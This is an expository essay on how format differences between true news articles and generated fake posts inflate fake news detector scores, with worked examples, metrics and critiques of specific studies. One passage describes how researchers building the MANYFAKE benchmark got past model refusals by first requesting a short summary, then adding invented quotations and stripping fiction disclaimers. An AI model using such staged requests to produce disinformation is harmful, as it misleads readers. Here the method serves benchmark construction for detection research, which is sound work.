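# Format shortcuts in benchmarks that set true news against generated fakes

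## What fake news benchmarks are built from and what their scores report

Fake news detection is the attempt to sort news items into true and false automatically, usually from the text alone. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of items already labeled true or false. A detector's score is how often its output matches the labels. In some newer benchmarks, a language model wrote the false items on request. Detectors often score above 99% on public collections. This is odd because, as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) points out, deciding whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text.

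A recent example is a detector by Jonnala and Devi. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026), a publisher's press release of 20 October, reported that it was more than 98% accurate on two datasets. Two days later, 刘 (2026) repeated the figure in *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The underlying paper, *Automatic fake news detection using an optimised transformer with deer hunting optimisation algorithm*, appeared in the *International Journal of Information and Computer Security*. The detector uses a transformer encoder, a neural network that relates each word to the words around it, and a search procedure modelled on how hunters stalk deer picks the network's settings. Neither Inderscience nor 刘 names the two datasets, and without them 98% is hard to interpret. Inderscience says the next step is the test that would matter most to a social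 media platform, which is to try the system on real social media content and see whether it can pick out deceptive material that closely resembles legitimate reporting.

### How a benchmark comes together

The builder of a fake news benchmark collects news items, labels each one true or false, and divides them into three sets. The conventional split, which Verma also uses as a reference point, is random, with 70% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and the same proportion of true and false items in each set. Developers train a detector on the training items, choose its settings using the validation items, and publish its score on the test items, which were not used in either earlier step.

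Holding items back in this way guards against memorising but does much less about quirks in how the builder made the collection, because a random split spreads every quirk across all three parts. If the true items in the training part all came from one publisher, so did the true items in the test part. Verma makes the general point by distinguishing a detector's error rate on material like the benchmark's from its error rate on the material it is used on. A benchmark score estimates the first rate, and it is a fair guide to the second only if the two kinds of material are roughly alike.

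Benchmark builders can easily get true items in bulk from news archives. False items take more work, and builders get them in three main ways.

The easiest way to collect fake news is to take articles from websites that fact-checkers have flagged as unreliable. NELA-GT, a family of large news collections, labels articles by source in this way, and the widely used ISOT corpus pairs articles from such sites with articles from a single newswire. These labels describe the outlet rather than the article, so an accurate football score published by a flagged site is counted as false.

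Other benchmarks are built from individually checked claims. LIAR consists of short claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated on a scale finer than true or false, and FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The true and false items in these benchmarks are at least the same kind of text, but they are short claims, while a detector in use may have to judge whole stories.

The remaining way is to have a language model write the false items. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, did this on a large scale for MANYFAKE, a benchmark of 6,798 fake articles. They began with 4,000 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, half true and half false, leaving out vague ratings such as "mixture" and "unproven". They then prompted models in four basic ways:

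- with little more than a topic or a style to follow;
- with a false statement, around which the model had to build a story;
- with a link to an existing article from an established news outlet, which the model had to imitate in a similar but false story;
- with true facts to distort, by altering small details, by attaching a true claim to the wrong context or by inventing a context.

The model often refused when asked for everything in a single request, so Wang and colleagues first asked for a summary of three to five sentences, then for a full article of about 450 to 650 words. Further rounds polished the result, for instance by adding made-up quotations from authorities, making the tone more journalistic or mixing in more true statements. A final clean-up deleted any disclaimer that the story was fictional.

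In a benchmark like this, an item's label depends on how the item was produced. Wang and colleagues count an item as fake if a model wrote it under instructions to fabricate or distort. Two researchers each read a sample of 480 drafts and the check found 49 problem cases. In 17 of these, the model had corrected the false statement it was supposed to spread, so a builder who skipped the check would have labelled those corrections false. Another 7 were refusals, 7 included a statement that they were fiction, and 18 made claims that the readers could not confirm as true or false. After filters had removed the corrections, refusals and admitted fictions, 96% of the sample passed, which seems a decent rate.

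The prompt also determines a fake's format. Wang and colleagues asked for articles and got articles, with lengths peaking around 450 words. If they had asked the same model for a false social media post on the same topic, they would have got a few dozen words, perhaps with a hashtag. A builder might reasonably ask for posts because many detectors are supposed to work on social media (Inderscience pitches Jonnala and Devi's system at the platforms), and because short outputs cost less and have fewer sentences to check. But the true items still come from the news archive, so a benchmark can end up setting true articles against false posts without anyone intending it.

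### One story written four ways

Suppose the council of Millbrook, an invented town, votes to close a footbridge until March for repairs, and nothing else happens. Here are four short items about it.

- True article: "MILLBROOK, Tuesday. The town council voted 6–3 to close the Mill Street footbridge until March while engineers replace two corroded supports, according to the minutes of the meeting."
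- False article: "MILLBROOK, Tuesday. The town council voted 6–3 to demolish the Mill Street footbridge and sell the land to a hotel developer, according to the minutes of the meeting."
- True post: "ugh, mill st footbridge shut till march!! council voted last night, rusty supports. long way round for school then"
- False post: "they are KNOCKING DOWN the mill st footbridge and selling the land for a hotel!! council voted last night"

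Veracity is whether an item's claims are true. It changes between the repair story and the hotel story but stays the same when an article becomes a post. Format is an item's length, tone, layout and genre (article, post or headline). Both articles above have 28 words and both posts have 19. Register is the wording typical of a kind of text. "According to the minutes" and the opening place name are typical of newswire prose, while "ugh" and the missing capitals are typical of casual posts.

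Provenance means who published an item and whether a person or a machine wrote it. Readers cannot tell the provenance of the four items above from their wording, since a reporter, a teenager or a language model could have written any of them. If a language model wrote the hotel story and a dataset's builders labelled it false, it is a generated fake.

A benchmark might contain only the true article and the false post. The rule "more than 25 words means true" would then label both correctly without any knowledge of the bridge. Applied to all four items, the same rule is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Word count is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not determine it in the task the dataset stands for. It is a format shortcut because it is a difference in format between the true and false items. The term "shortcut learning"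 goes back to Geirhos and colleagues (2020). According to Verma's summary, they use it to mean relying on decision rules that succeed on benchmark data and fail once the data change.

Verma also gives the idea a compact mathematical form. Write each document as a pair (*s*, *c*), where *c* is the content that bears on truth and *s* is a "provenance signature", the style, formatting and editorial habits of the publisher. Let *y* be the label. The trouble arises when

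I(*s*; *y*) in the benchmark ≫ I(*s*; *y*) in use,

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The same reasoning applies when a prompt, and no publisher, has set the style. In the two-item benchmark, knowing whether an item is an article or a post settles the label completely, which is worth one bit. With all four items it is worth zero bits. Training pushes a detector towards fewer errors on the benchmark, and nothing in that process favours *c* over *s*. If *s* is easier to extract, the detector will use it. Verma concludes that a bigger model or a bigger dataset of the same kind does not remove the bias, and that only different data or a different test procedure can.

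Cleaning the text removes only some format shortcuts. Jonnala and Devi remove web addresses, punctuation and very common words before their analysis. In the Millbrook example, this would delete the exclamation marks but leave "minutes", "ugh" and most of the difference in length.

### Accuracy, F1 and the other scores

Papers on detection report several scores, all calculated by counting how often a detector's output matches the labels. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 items, 200 of them false.

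| | Detector outputs "false" | Detector outputs "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled false | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Items labelled true | 60 | 740 | 800 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which output and label agree, here (180 + 740) / 1,000, or 92%. Precision is the share of the detector's "false" outputs that are correct, 180 out of 240, or 75%. Recall is the share of the false items that the detector catches, 180 out of 200, or 90%. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

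F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82.

That is the F1 for the false items. Treating the true items as the target gives an F1 of about 0.95, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.88. Macro F1 is useful when one class is much larger than the other. A detector that labels everything "true" would have an accuracy of 80% on this test set while catching no fakes, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

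Press coverage tends to blur these measures. Inderscience describes an accuracy above 98% as "missing just one or two fake news items in every 100". If that means one or two of every 100 fakes, it is a claim about recall, which does not follow from the accuracy figure. On the test set above, 98% accuracy allows 20 errors. If all 20 were missed fakes, the detector would be missing one fake in ten.

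MANYFAKE contains only fakes, so accuracy and recall on it are the same number, and a detector that called everything fake would score 100%. A test must also include true items to measure how often a detector raises false alarms.

Many detectors give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and label it false if the score is above some threshold. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores rank the items, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose three false items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two true items score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false item with a true one, and the false item scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

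Each of these scores means little without its dataset. Gautam (2026), in *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News*, reports 79% accuracy for a system tested on the 72,095 items of the WELFake dataset. WELFake combines several existing datasets, according to ITEC's *Paper accepted in IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems Journal*. The Indore system may be worse than Jonnala and Devi's, which scored 98%, or WELFake may offer fewer easy clues than the two unnamed datasets. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

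### Three tasks with one answer key

How a detector could come to depend on such clues varies with its type. A trained detector, such as Jonnala and Devi's, is a classifier fitted to labelled examples from a benchmark. It can pick up any regularity that separates the labels, including one that exists only in that benchmark. A prompted detector is a language model asked for a verdict without being trained on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues test detectors of this type, some with explicit reasoning and some without. Such a detector cannot have learned from the labels that short items are false, but it may have its own biases, such as one against machine-written text. High scores are also less certain for prompted detectors. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which both language models and human judges reached only about 60% accuracy on fake news that people had written together with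 AI.

With either type, a detector can produce a correct output in at least three ways. It may be judging truth, recognising machine-written text, or recognising a publisher. Each task has legitimate uses. A teacher, for example, might want to know if a machine wrote an essay, regardless of its accuracy. But if every true item in a benchmark comes from one newswire and every false item from one language model, all three tasks have the same correct answers, and a detector could get a perfect score by doing any one of them. In use, a detector that recognises machine text would reject an accurate AI-written summary of the Millbrook minutes, and it would pass the hotel story if a person had made it up.

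One remedy is to include the missing combinations. *Exploring the Power of Dual Deep Learning for Fake News Detection* introduced ERAF-News, a dataset of real news, fake news, AI-generated true news and AI-generated fake news. On such a dataset, a detector that treats all machine-written text as false gets the AI-generated true items wrong, which lowers its score. However, the four categories don't control for length or layout, so the true items could still be articles and the false ones posts.

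## How a difference in format raises a detection score

Suppose a benchmark sets true news articles against false social media posts, and a detector trained on it scores 96%. The argument that this score overstates the detector's ability to judge truth has five premises:

1. In the benchmark, format predicts the label.
2. Format is easier to learn than veracity.
3. Training rewards whatever predicts the label.
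4. A random test split keeps the same link between format and label.
5. In use, the link is weaker or absent.

None of these holds for every benchmark and every detector, so each needs its own evidence.

### How much format alone can score

How well format predicts the label varies between datasets, and there is a standard way to measure it. Suppose half the items are true and half are false. For each format *f*, let P(*f*) be the share of the true items that have it and Q(*f*) the share of the false items that do. The formats can be as coarse as "article" and "post" or as fine as every combination of length, tone and layout. The total variation distance between the two classes is

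TV = ½ Σ |P(*f*) − Q(*f*)|.

For any group of formats, the share of true items that fall in it may differ from the share of false items that do. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest such difference across all possible groups. It is 0 if both classes have the same mix of formats and 1 if they have no format in common.

For example, suppose 80% of the true items and 10% of the false items are articles, and the rest are posts. The biggest gap is 70 percentage points, so TV is 0.7. A detector that sees only the format does best by choosing, for each format, whichever label is commoner there. Its accuracy is then

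½ Σ max(P(*f*), Q(*f*)) = ½(1 + TV).

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. Summed over all formats, the averages come to 1 and the half-differences come to TV. In the example, the formula gives 85%. This matches the accuracy of the rule "articles are true, posts are false", which gets 80% of the true items and 90% of the false ones right. Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018), in *Mimic and Classify*, state the result as a minimum error rate of ½ − ½TV and call it folklore.

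Nobody knows the exact distribution of length, tone and layout in a real collection, but any format-only rule gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the formats of true and false items. According to *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020), TV is at least the rule's accuracy on one class plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. If a word-count threshold correctly classifies 90% of the true items and 85% of the false ones, TV is at least 0.75, subject to sampling error. A low score is less informative because another format-only rule might do better.

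In some benchmarks the link is weak. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that true and false items in Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, had similar distributions of sentiment and style. A benchmark of true articles and false posts is at the other extreme, with a TV at or near 1. A detector can learn "long means false" as easily as "short means false", and in Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu collection that Haroon (2026) examined in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, the false items are the longer ones.

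### What a detector picks up in training

A detector can separate articles from posts by comparing their length to a single threshold, but judging whether the repair story about the Millbrook footbridge or the hotel story is true requires knowing what the council decided, which is not in the text.

Wan and colleagues built a dataset called NQ-Misinfo by turning questions and answers into plain sentences, using either the right answer or a wrong one. Little except the facts separates the two classes, and existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. On ISOT, by contrast, Verma trained a simple word-frequency detector on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, and it reached an F1 of 0.933. This result shows that a detector can learn surface differences from very few examples, but not how easily it can learn format alone, because ISOT's classes also differ in publisher and topic.

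A model can also rely on a feature that is easy to learn over one that is more accurate. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with two features. One matched the label 90% of the time, and the other matched it 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Neural networks relied on the stronger signal more than the best possible classifier would have. Purely linear models showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units produced it.

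Training does not favor content over other features that predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with two features that each predicted the label perfectly. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 always above a truck. Shuffling the digits between images reduced the trained networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not change it. The networks had relied only on the digits, although the photographs alone would have been enough to predict the label.

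That task is artificial and uses images, so the effect may be weaker in a news detector, but Wan and colleagues saw something similar in text. They had a language model rewrite true and false items to insert a cue, such as a formal or informal tone, and varied how often the cue matched the label. Their detector used DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, with a small classifier on top. Its accuracy climbed towards 100% as the cue matched the label more often.

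This part of the argument applies only to trained detectors, since prompted ones never learn from the benchmark's labels.

### The same detector on three test sets

A random split can't reveal which rule a detector has learned if several rules work equally well throughout the collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location. A network that had learned shape would have scored the same on the original test.

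The effect on a fake news score is easy to calculate for an invented detector. On 90% of items, chosen at random, it follows format, outputting "true" for articles and "false" for posts. On the other 10% it judges the content and is right 60% of the time. If format agrees with the label on a share *q* of the items, its accuracy is

0.9*q* + 0.1 × 0.6.

| Test set | *q* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every true item is an article, every false item a post | 1 | 96% |
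| Half of each class are articles, half are posts | 0.5 | 51% |
| Every true item is a post, every false item an article | 0 | 6% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. A random split of the mismatched benchmark has *q* = 1 in both the training set and the test set, so the published figure would be 96%. Figures far below 50% also occur in experiments. Wan and colleagues measured several when they reversed a link between training and testing.

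This detector could score higher than 51% if its developers retrained it on matched data. It now classifies nine items out of ten by format, which is no better than chance when formats are matched. In matched training data, format would not predict whether an item is true, so training would stop rewarding its use. The detector could then judge every item by content and reach 60%, assuming it is as accurate on the rest as on the original 10%. It might even improve on that, since all of its training would go into content. So 60% is a better guide than 51% to what the method could achieve, though 51% describes the detector as it stands.

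### When posts really are false more often

One objection to the claim that the link between format and truth weakens in use is that false stories may really be more common in posts than in articles. If so, format is evidence, and a detector should use it.

This is partly right. Hermann and colleagues point out that when two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier may put some weight on the shortcut, so they count only the weight beyond that amount as bias. In the example above, if format agreed with the truth for 70% of the items on some platform (*q* = 0.7), the detector would be 69% accurate, compared with the 60% it could get from content alone. It would be more accurate than content alone whenever *q* was above 0.6.

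The detector is right on 96% of the items whose format fits the pattern but only 6% of those whose format doesn't, so its accuracy can also be written as 0.96*q* + 0.06(1 − *q*). Out of 1,000 items on this platform, 300 would be true posts or false articles, and it would get 282 of them wrong. It would flag nearly every accurate post by a resident about the footbridge, and it would pass the hotel story almost every time someone laid it out as a news report. A platform gains little from a detector like this, because a moderator could apply the rule "distrust posts" without one.

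The link between format and truth is also easy to break. Anyone who wants to spread a false story can ask a language model for an article, and MANYFAKE was built with thousands of such requests. True posts may not sound like a newspaper either, because, as Wan and colleagues note, real content on social platforms may take on a subjective style to attract engagement.

Even where format and truth are really linked, a detector trained on a mismatched benchmark learns the wrong strength for that link. The builder's prompt set *q* to 1, and the collection can't show whether *q* on a given platform is 0.7 or 0.55. At 0.55 the detector would be 55.5% accurate, worse than judging content alone. A better detector would treat format as weak evidence that content can override, but it would need true posts and false articles in its training data to learn how weak.

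### Available shortcuts and used ones

A feature is available as a shortcut if it predicts the label in the dataset, and a detector uses the shortcut if its outputs depend on that feature. TV measures how available format is as a shortcut, and calculating it doesn't require training any detector on the full text. Finding out whether a particular detector uses format requires an experiment on that detector.

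A feature can line up with the label in the training set without the detector relying on it. Wan and colleagues chose training sets in which a feature such as sentiment or style lined up with the label, then tested on items where the pairing was reversed. On Pheme, reversing sentiment cut the accuracy of their DeBERTa detector by about two thirds compared with a random training set of the same size. On AntiVax, a collection of tweets about Covid vaccines, reversing style made no difference, and the detector still classified every item correctly. It evidently relied on something other than style. That could have been the content or another shortcut, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

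A different experiment gave more direct evidence that detectors use shortcuts in their training data. Detectors trained on misinformation data with inserted positive or negative sentiment were then tested on two ordinary sentiment datasets, where their accuracy rose by up to 26.7%. They had partly learned to classify sentiment, even though all their training labels were about truth.

Inflation is the amount by which a benchmark score exceeds what the same detector would get on similar items with matched formats, which is 96 − 51 = 45 points in the worked example. Failure to transfer is a separate effect. It is a drop in the score when the detector is tested on another dataset, and it can have many causes besides format.

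In Haroon's Urdu experiments, a detector based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, scored an F1 of 0.929 on Ax-to-Grind. Haroon then cut every article to at most 50 words, which removed much of the difference in length between true and fake articles, and retrained the detector. F1 fell by only 0.007. But the detector trained on full-length articles did poorly when tested on Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection with equal numbers of true and false items. It labelled 99.7% of the items fake and was 50.1% accurate.

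According to Haroon, nearly everything looked fake because Notri-Fact's articles, both true and false, are about as long as the fakes in Ax-to-Grind or longer. This seems plausible to me, though the collections also differ in topic, with more politics in one and more cricket and film in the other.

The 50-word cap is also an imperfect control, because the true items in Ax-to-Grind average only 35 words and a capped fake can still be longer than a typical true item. If the result is taken at face value, though, the detector probably used length but didn't need it, because other features did nearly as well once most of the length difference was gone. On that reading, length had inflated the score very little, and the transfer still failed almost completely.

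A detector can also transfer well to another benchmark while its score remains inflated. If two teams each set news articles against model-written posts, a detector trained on one team's benchmark might still score 96% on the other's, because it can rely on the same difference in format in both.

A change in the share of fakes can also lower a detector's score and be mistaken for lost ability. When Verma tested a detector on unfamiliar topics, its F1 fell by 18 points, mostly because the test set had far fewer fakes and the decision threshold no longer suited that share.

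### More data and larger models

Adding test items makes a score more precise without making it less biased. With 1,000 test items, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. With 100,000 items, the margin shrinks to about 0.12 points, but the score is still around 96%, compared with 51% when the formats match.

Adding training items can help under certain conditions, which Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule has a fixed cost *L*, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a running cost *d*, the extra bits per item needed to make up for its imperfect predictions. With *N* training items the total is

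*L* + *N* × *d*.

A simple rule has a low *L*, so it needs fewer bits in total when data are scarce. A complex rule needs fewer only if its *d* is lower and *N* exceeds the difference in *L* divided by the difference in *d*. Suppose a format rule has an *L* of 100 bits and a *d* of 0.3 bits per item, while a content rule has an *L* of 20,100 and a *d* of 0.1. The content rule needs fewer bits after 20,000 / 0.2 = 100,000 items. If the builder adds enough true posts and false articles to raise the format rule's *d* to 0.5, that threshold falls to 50,000 items.

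If every true item is an article and every false item a post, however, the format rule makes no errors. No content rule can make fewer, so the simpler format rule keeps its advantage no matter how large the benchmark grows.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than all at once as in the theory. The experiments also showed that more data can do harm, because with enough images the networks stopped relying on the digits and used watermarks that were harder to learn but predicted the label better. In a fake news benchmark, the equivalent might be a subtle pattern in the text of the language model that wrote the fakes.

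A larger model faces the same problem. Verma notes that no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles, so a rule based on publisher and a rule based on truth get the same training score. In Verma's tests, the performance of the larger model, DistilBERT, fell more than that of a linear model when the topics changed. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that deeper networks relied more on the easy feature. Combining several networks may not help, because Shah and colleagues found that ensembles could have the same bias toward simple features.

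Pretraining is a partial exception. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned a lot about the world can pick up a complex rule from fewer examples. A detector built on such a model might start judging content sooner when format predicts the label imperfectly, but training still doesn't reward it for doing so when format is a perfect predictor.

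## Length, tone and layout as clues to the label

A detector receives only text, so it has to infer whether an item is an article or a post, mainly from length, tone and layout. Some of these clues are almost enough to predict the label on their own, while others help only in combination. Few of them indicate the same label in every collection.

### Length

Length is the number of words in an item, not the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model processes. The Millbrook articles are only nine words longer than the posts, but real articles are usually much longer.

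Suppose half the items in a benchmark are true articles, which average 400 words with a standard deviation of 150. The other half are false posts, which average 40 words with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that both lengths follow a normal distribution. A cut-off of 100 words is two standard deviations below the average article, so it misclassifies 2.3% of the articles. It is four standard deviations above the average post, so it misclassifies about 3 posts in 100,000. The accuracy of the rule "more than 100 words means true" is

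½ (0.977 + 0.99997) ≈ 0.989,

or about 99%. Lowering the cut-off to 85 words barely changes this. Real word counts are skewed, with a few very long items, but the averages here are so far apart that the exact shapes make little difference.

Some detectors read only the start of an item; Haroon's, for instance, stopped after 256 tokens. Such a detector could still use length as a clue in this benchmark, because a 40-word post ends well before the limit and most of the articles run past it.

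Length gives away much less when all the items are articles. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation, the best cut-off lies halfway between their averages, and its accuracy is

Φ(gap ÷ (2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. With a gap of 214 words and a standard deviation of 600, this is Φ(0.18), or about 57%.

The standard deviation in that example is invented, but the gap comes from WELFake, where Haroon counted an average of 893 words in false articles and 679 in true ones. Other studies found the opposite. *This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared political stories from well-known news organisations with stories from fake news sites, and the true stories were significantly longer in both of its collections. *Dac-Fake* (Jain, Gopalani and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a combination of two political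 news datasets, McIntire and PolitiFact. So did *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) in another set of articles and *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* (2023) in short posts about Covid-19.

| Collection | Average true item | Average false item | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntire and PolitiFact | 958 tokens | 730 tokens | Jain and colleagues |
| News articles | 739 words | 491 words | *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* |
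| Covid-19 postings | 30 words | 21 words | *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* |
| ISOT | 395 words | 429 words | Haroon |
| WELFake | 679 words | 893 words | Haroon |
| Ax-to-Grind | 35 words | 117 words | Haroon |

The direction of the length gap in WELFake depends on reading the dataset's label codes correctly (Haroon takes 0 to mean fake). Ax-to-Grind is the safer example of longer fakes, and its gap is also much larger in relative terms.

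Whether the true or the false items are longer seems to depend on where the builders got them. Haroon's explanation for Ax-to-Grind is that its true items are brief wire dispatches, while misinformation sites tend to publish long opinion pieces. For the Covid postings, *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* suggests that defending a fact takes more words than making something up. Claiming that garlic cures Covid-19 takes one line, but a rebuttal may have to cite studies. Both explanations are plausible, but neither would justify a general rule linking length to truth.

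Averages can also exaggerate the typical difference in length. In *Credibility-based Fake News Detection*, true articles are 51% longer than fakes on average, but the median true article (461 words) is only 9% longer than the median fake (424 words). A minority of very long true articles accounts for most of the difference in averages. The average for Ax-to-Grind is also skewed by long items. It is 96 tokens, but half the items have 39 or fewer.

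Even sister datasets can differ in how article length relates to the label. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that true and false articles written by people have similar average lengths in GossipCop++, while in PolitiFact++ the true ones are about ten times as long on average.

### Whether length caused Haroon's transfer failure

The most striking evidence that a detector can rely on length comes from Haroon's Urdu experiment. A detector trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled nearly everything in Notri-Fact fake, although only half of it was.

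The macro F1 of 0.005 that Haroon gives for the test on Notri-Fact cannot be correct. The detector labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 items "fake", so its precision on fakes was about 0.5 and its recall was almost 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. Even if its F1 on true items were zero, the macro F1 would be about 0.33.

The figure of 0.005 does fit the F1 for true items alone. The detector passed 38 items as true, out of 6,677 that really were. If 17 of the 38 were correct, the F1 for true items is

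2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) ≈ 0.005,

and the accuracy comes to 50.1%, as Haroon reports. The macro F1 would then be about 0.34.

The correction weakens the part of Haroon's argument which holds that an ordinary failure to generalise would give an F1 near 0.50, and that a value near zero is possible only if the detector has learned a single rule unrelated to meaning. An F1 near zero on one class shows only that the detector almost never chose that class. Any difference between the collections, whether in length, topic or wording, could have this effect if it pushed nearly every item over the decision threshold.

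Some of the evidence points to length. Haroon also trained a detector on Notri-Fact, which has almost no length gap: true articles average about 160 words and false ones about 170. The detector transferred reasonably well to Ax-to-Grind, with an F1 of 0.771.

The English results fit this pattern less well, because transfer can evidently fail just as badly when the training classes differ little in length. ISOT's two classes are also close in length, but a detector that Haroon trained on ISOT was only 50.1% accurate on WELFake. Haroon attributes this failure mainly to publisher style, since all of ISOT's true articles come from Reuters.

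In a related experiment on sarcasm, Haroon reports that a detector trained on tweets averaging about 14 words in both classes gave nearly every item in a collection of longer forum posts the same label. This suggests that such a failure can occur without a length gap between the training classes, but the evidence is weak because Haroon also writes that a technical error kept the experiment from being completed.

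Length is a plausible cause of the collapse, but the experiment with the 50-word cap doesn't prove it either. The cap left some of the length gap in place. It also left more than half the items unchanged, because half have 39 tokens or fewer and an item never has more words than tokens. More importantly, Haroon didn't use Notri-Fact, where the failure had occurred, to test the detector trained on capped articles.

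Two further experiments could test whether the detector treats length as a sign of fakery. In the first, which needs no new training, a researcher could cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words, the average for a true item in Ax-to-Grind, and run the original detector on them. If the detector relies on length, it should label far fewer of the shortened articles fake, whether they are true or false.

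Cutting an article also removes content, so the second experiment would change the training data and leave the test articles alone:

1. Sort the Ax-to-Grind items into narrow bands of length and keep equal numbers of true and false items in each band.
2. Train one detector on these items and a control detector on the same number of items drawn at random, which preserves the length gap.
3. Test both on Notri-Fact, and repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, since Haroon used only one.

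If the control labels nearly everything fake and the matched detector doesn't, the length gap caused the collapse. If both label nearly everything fake, something other than the length gap was enough to cause it.

### Tone

Tone has at least three parts. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is, subjectivity is how far it expresses opinion or feeling, and formality is how closely it follows the conventions of careful writing. The true Millbrook article is neutral, objective and formal, while the true post ("ugh, mill st footbridge shut till march!!") is negative, subjective and informal. The three don't always go together. For example, "Regrettably, the council has resolved to close a much-loved crossing" is negative and subjective but quite formal.

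A common way to measure sentiment is to count words from lists of positive and negative terms. This is quick but crude. The post contains the phrase "rusty supports", and a program that lists "support" as a positive word would count this reference to corroded metal as positive.

The results for sentiment conflict. In the Covid-19 postings, 72% of the fakes that weren't neutral were negative, compared with 62% of the true items. That difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't help a detector much. *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* reports that 2,512 of 4,080 fakes were very negative, as were 1,794 of 4,480 true items. The best rule that uses only these sentiment categories, "very negative means fake", gets 61% of the items right.

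Horne and Adalı found stronger negative emotion in the fakes in one of their collections. *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News* (2019) found no significant difference in sentiment, although the fakes used 40% more adverbs. In *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017), the fakes contained more positive words than the legitimate articles.

A strong tone clue is easy to create by accident. A prompt for "an angry post" gives every false item the same mood, and Wan and colleagues showed that rewriting alone can add a tone that a detector will learn.

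Tone is part of writing style, and two studies from 2017 seem to conflict on how well style reveals fake news. Horne and Adalı separated 75 true stories from 75 fake ones with 71% accuracy using only four features of the body text: the number of nouns, the number of quotations, the word count and the variety of the vocabulary. Four features of the headlines gave 78%. Guessing would have given 50% in both cases. Fake headlines were longer, with more words in capitals and more proper nouns, as if the writer had tried to fit the whole story into the title.

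Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) got a much worse result in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*. They used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had checked claim by claim. The articles came from nine political publishers, three mainstream, three left-wing and three right-wing. Potthast and colleagues measured style through short sequences of letters, common words, parts of speech, readability scores, quotations, links and paragraph lengths. For their tests on political news, they never used the same publisher's articles for both training and testing.

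Writing style distinguished hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78. The left-wing and right-wing publishers resembled each other enough that a classifier trained without any left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as hyperpartisan. Satire was also fairly easy to separate from real news, with an F1 of 0.81, although that test used an ordinary train-test split, so the score may partly reflect recognition of publishers.

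The best F1 for fake news was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 that labelling every article fake would have scored. The style classifiers were 55% accurate, while labelling every article real would have been 61% accurate.

Horne and Adalı compared trusted outlets with fake news sites, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the type of outlet. Potthast and colleagues tested fake news detection only within the hyperpartisan publishers, because the mainstream publishers had no articles rated mostly false and only eight rated a mixture of true and false. Their classifier had to tell a partisan site's true stories from its false ones, which is much closer to judging whether a story is true.

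The figures can also be used to estimate how much the choice of true items can matter. The hyperpartisan classifier recognised 89% of hyperpartisan articles and 62% of mainstream ones. On a balanced benchmark of true mainstream articles and false hyperpartisan ones, it would be about 75% accurate if the false articles were as recognisable as hyperpartisan articles in general. When true and false articles came from the same kind of publisher, a classifier using style was only 55% accurate. These were older classifiers and articles from 2016, so a modern language model might extract more from style, but it would also be better at recognising outlets.

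### Layout

Layout covers an item's visual arrangement and the elements around its claims, such as links, quotation marks, hashtags, emoji, datelines and image credits. The Millbrook article opens with a dateline ("MILLBROOK, Tuesday"), and a newspaper's website might add a photographer's name. The post might end with a hashtag for the town and a frowning emoji, but none of these layout features affects whether the bridge is closing.

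Jain and colleagues counted several such features in the McIntire and PolitiFact articles:

| Average per article | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of quoted content | 18.73 | 3.10 |
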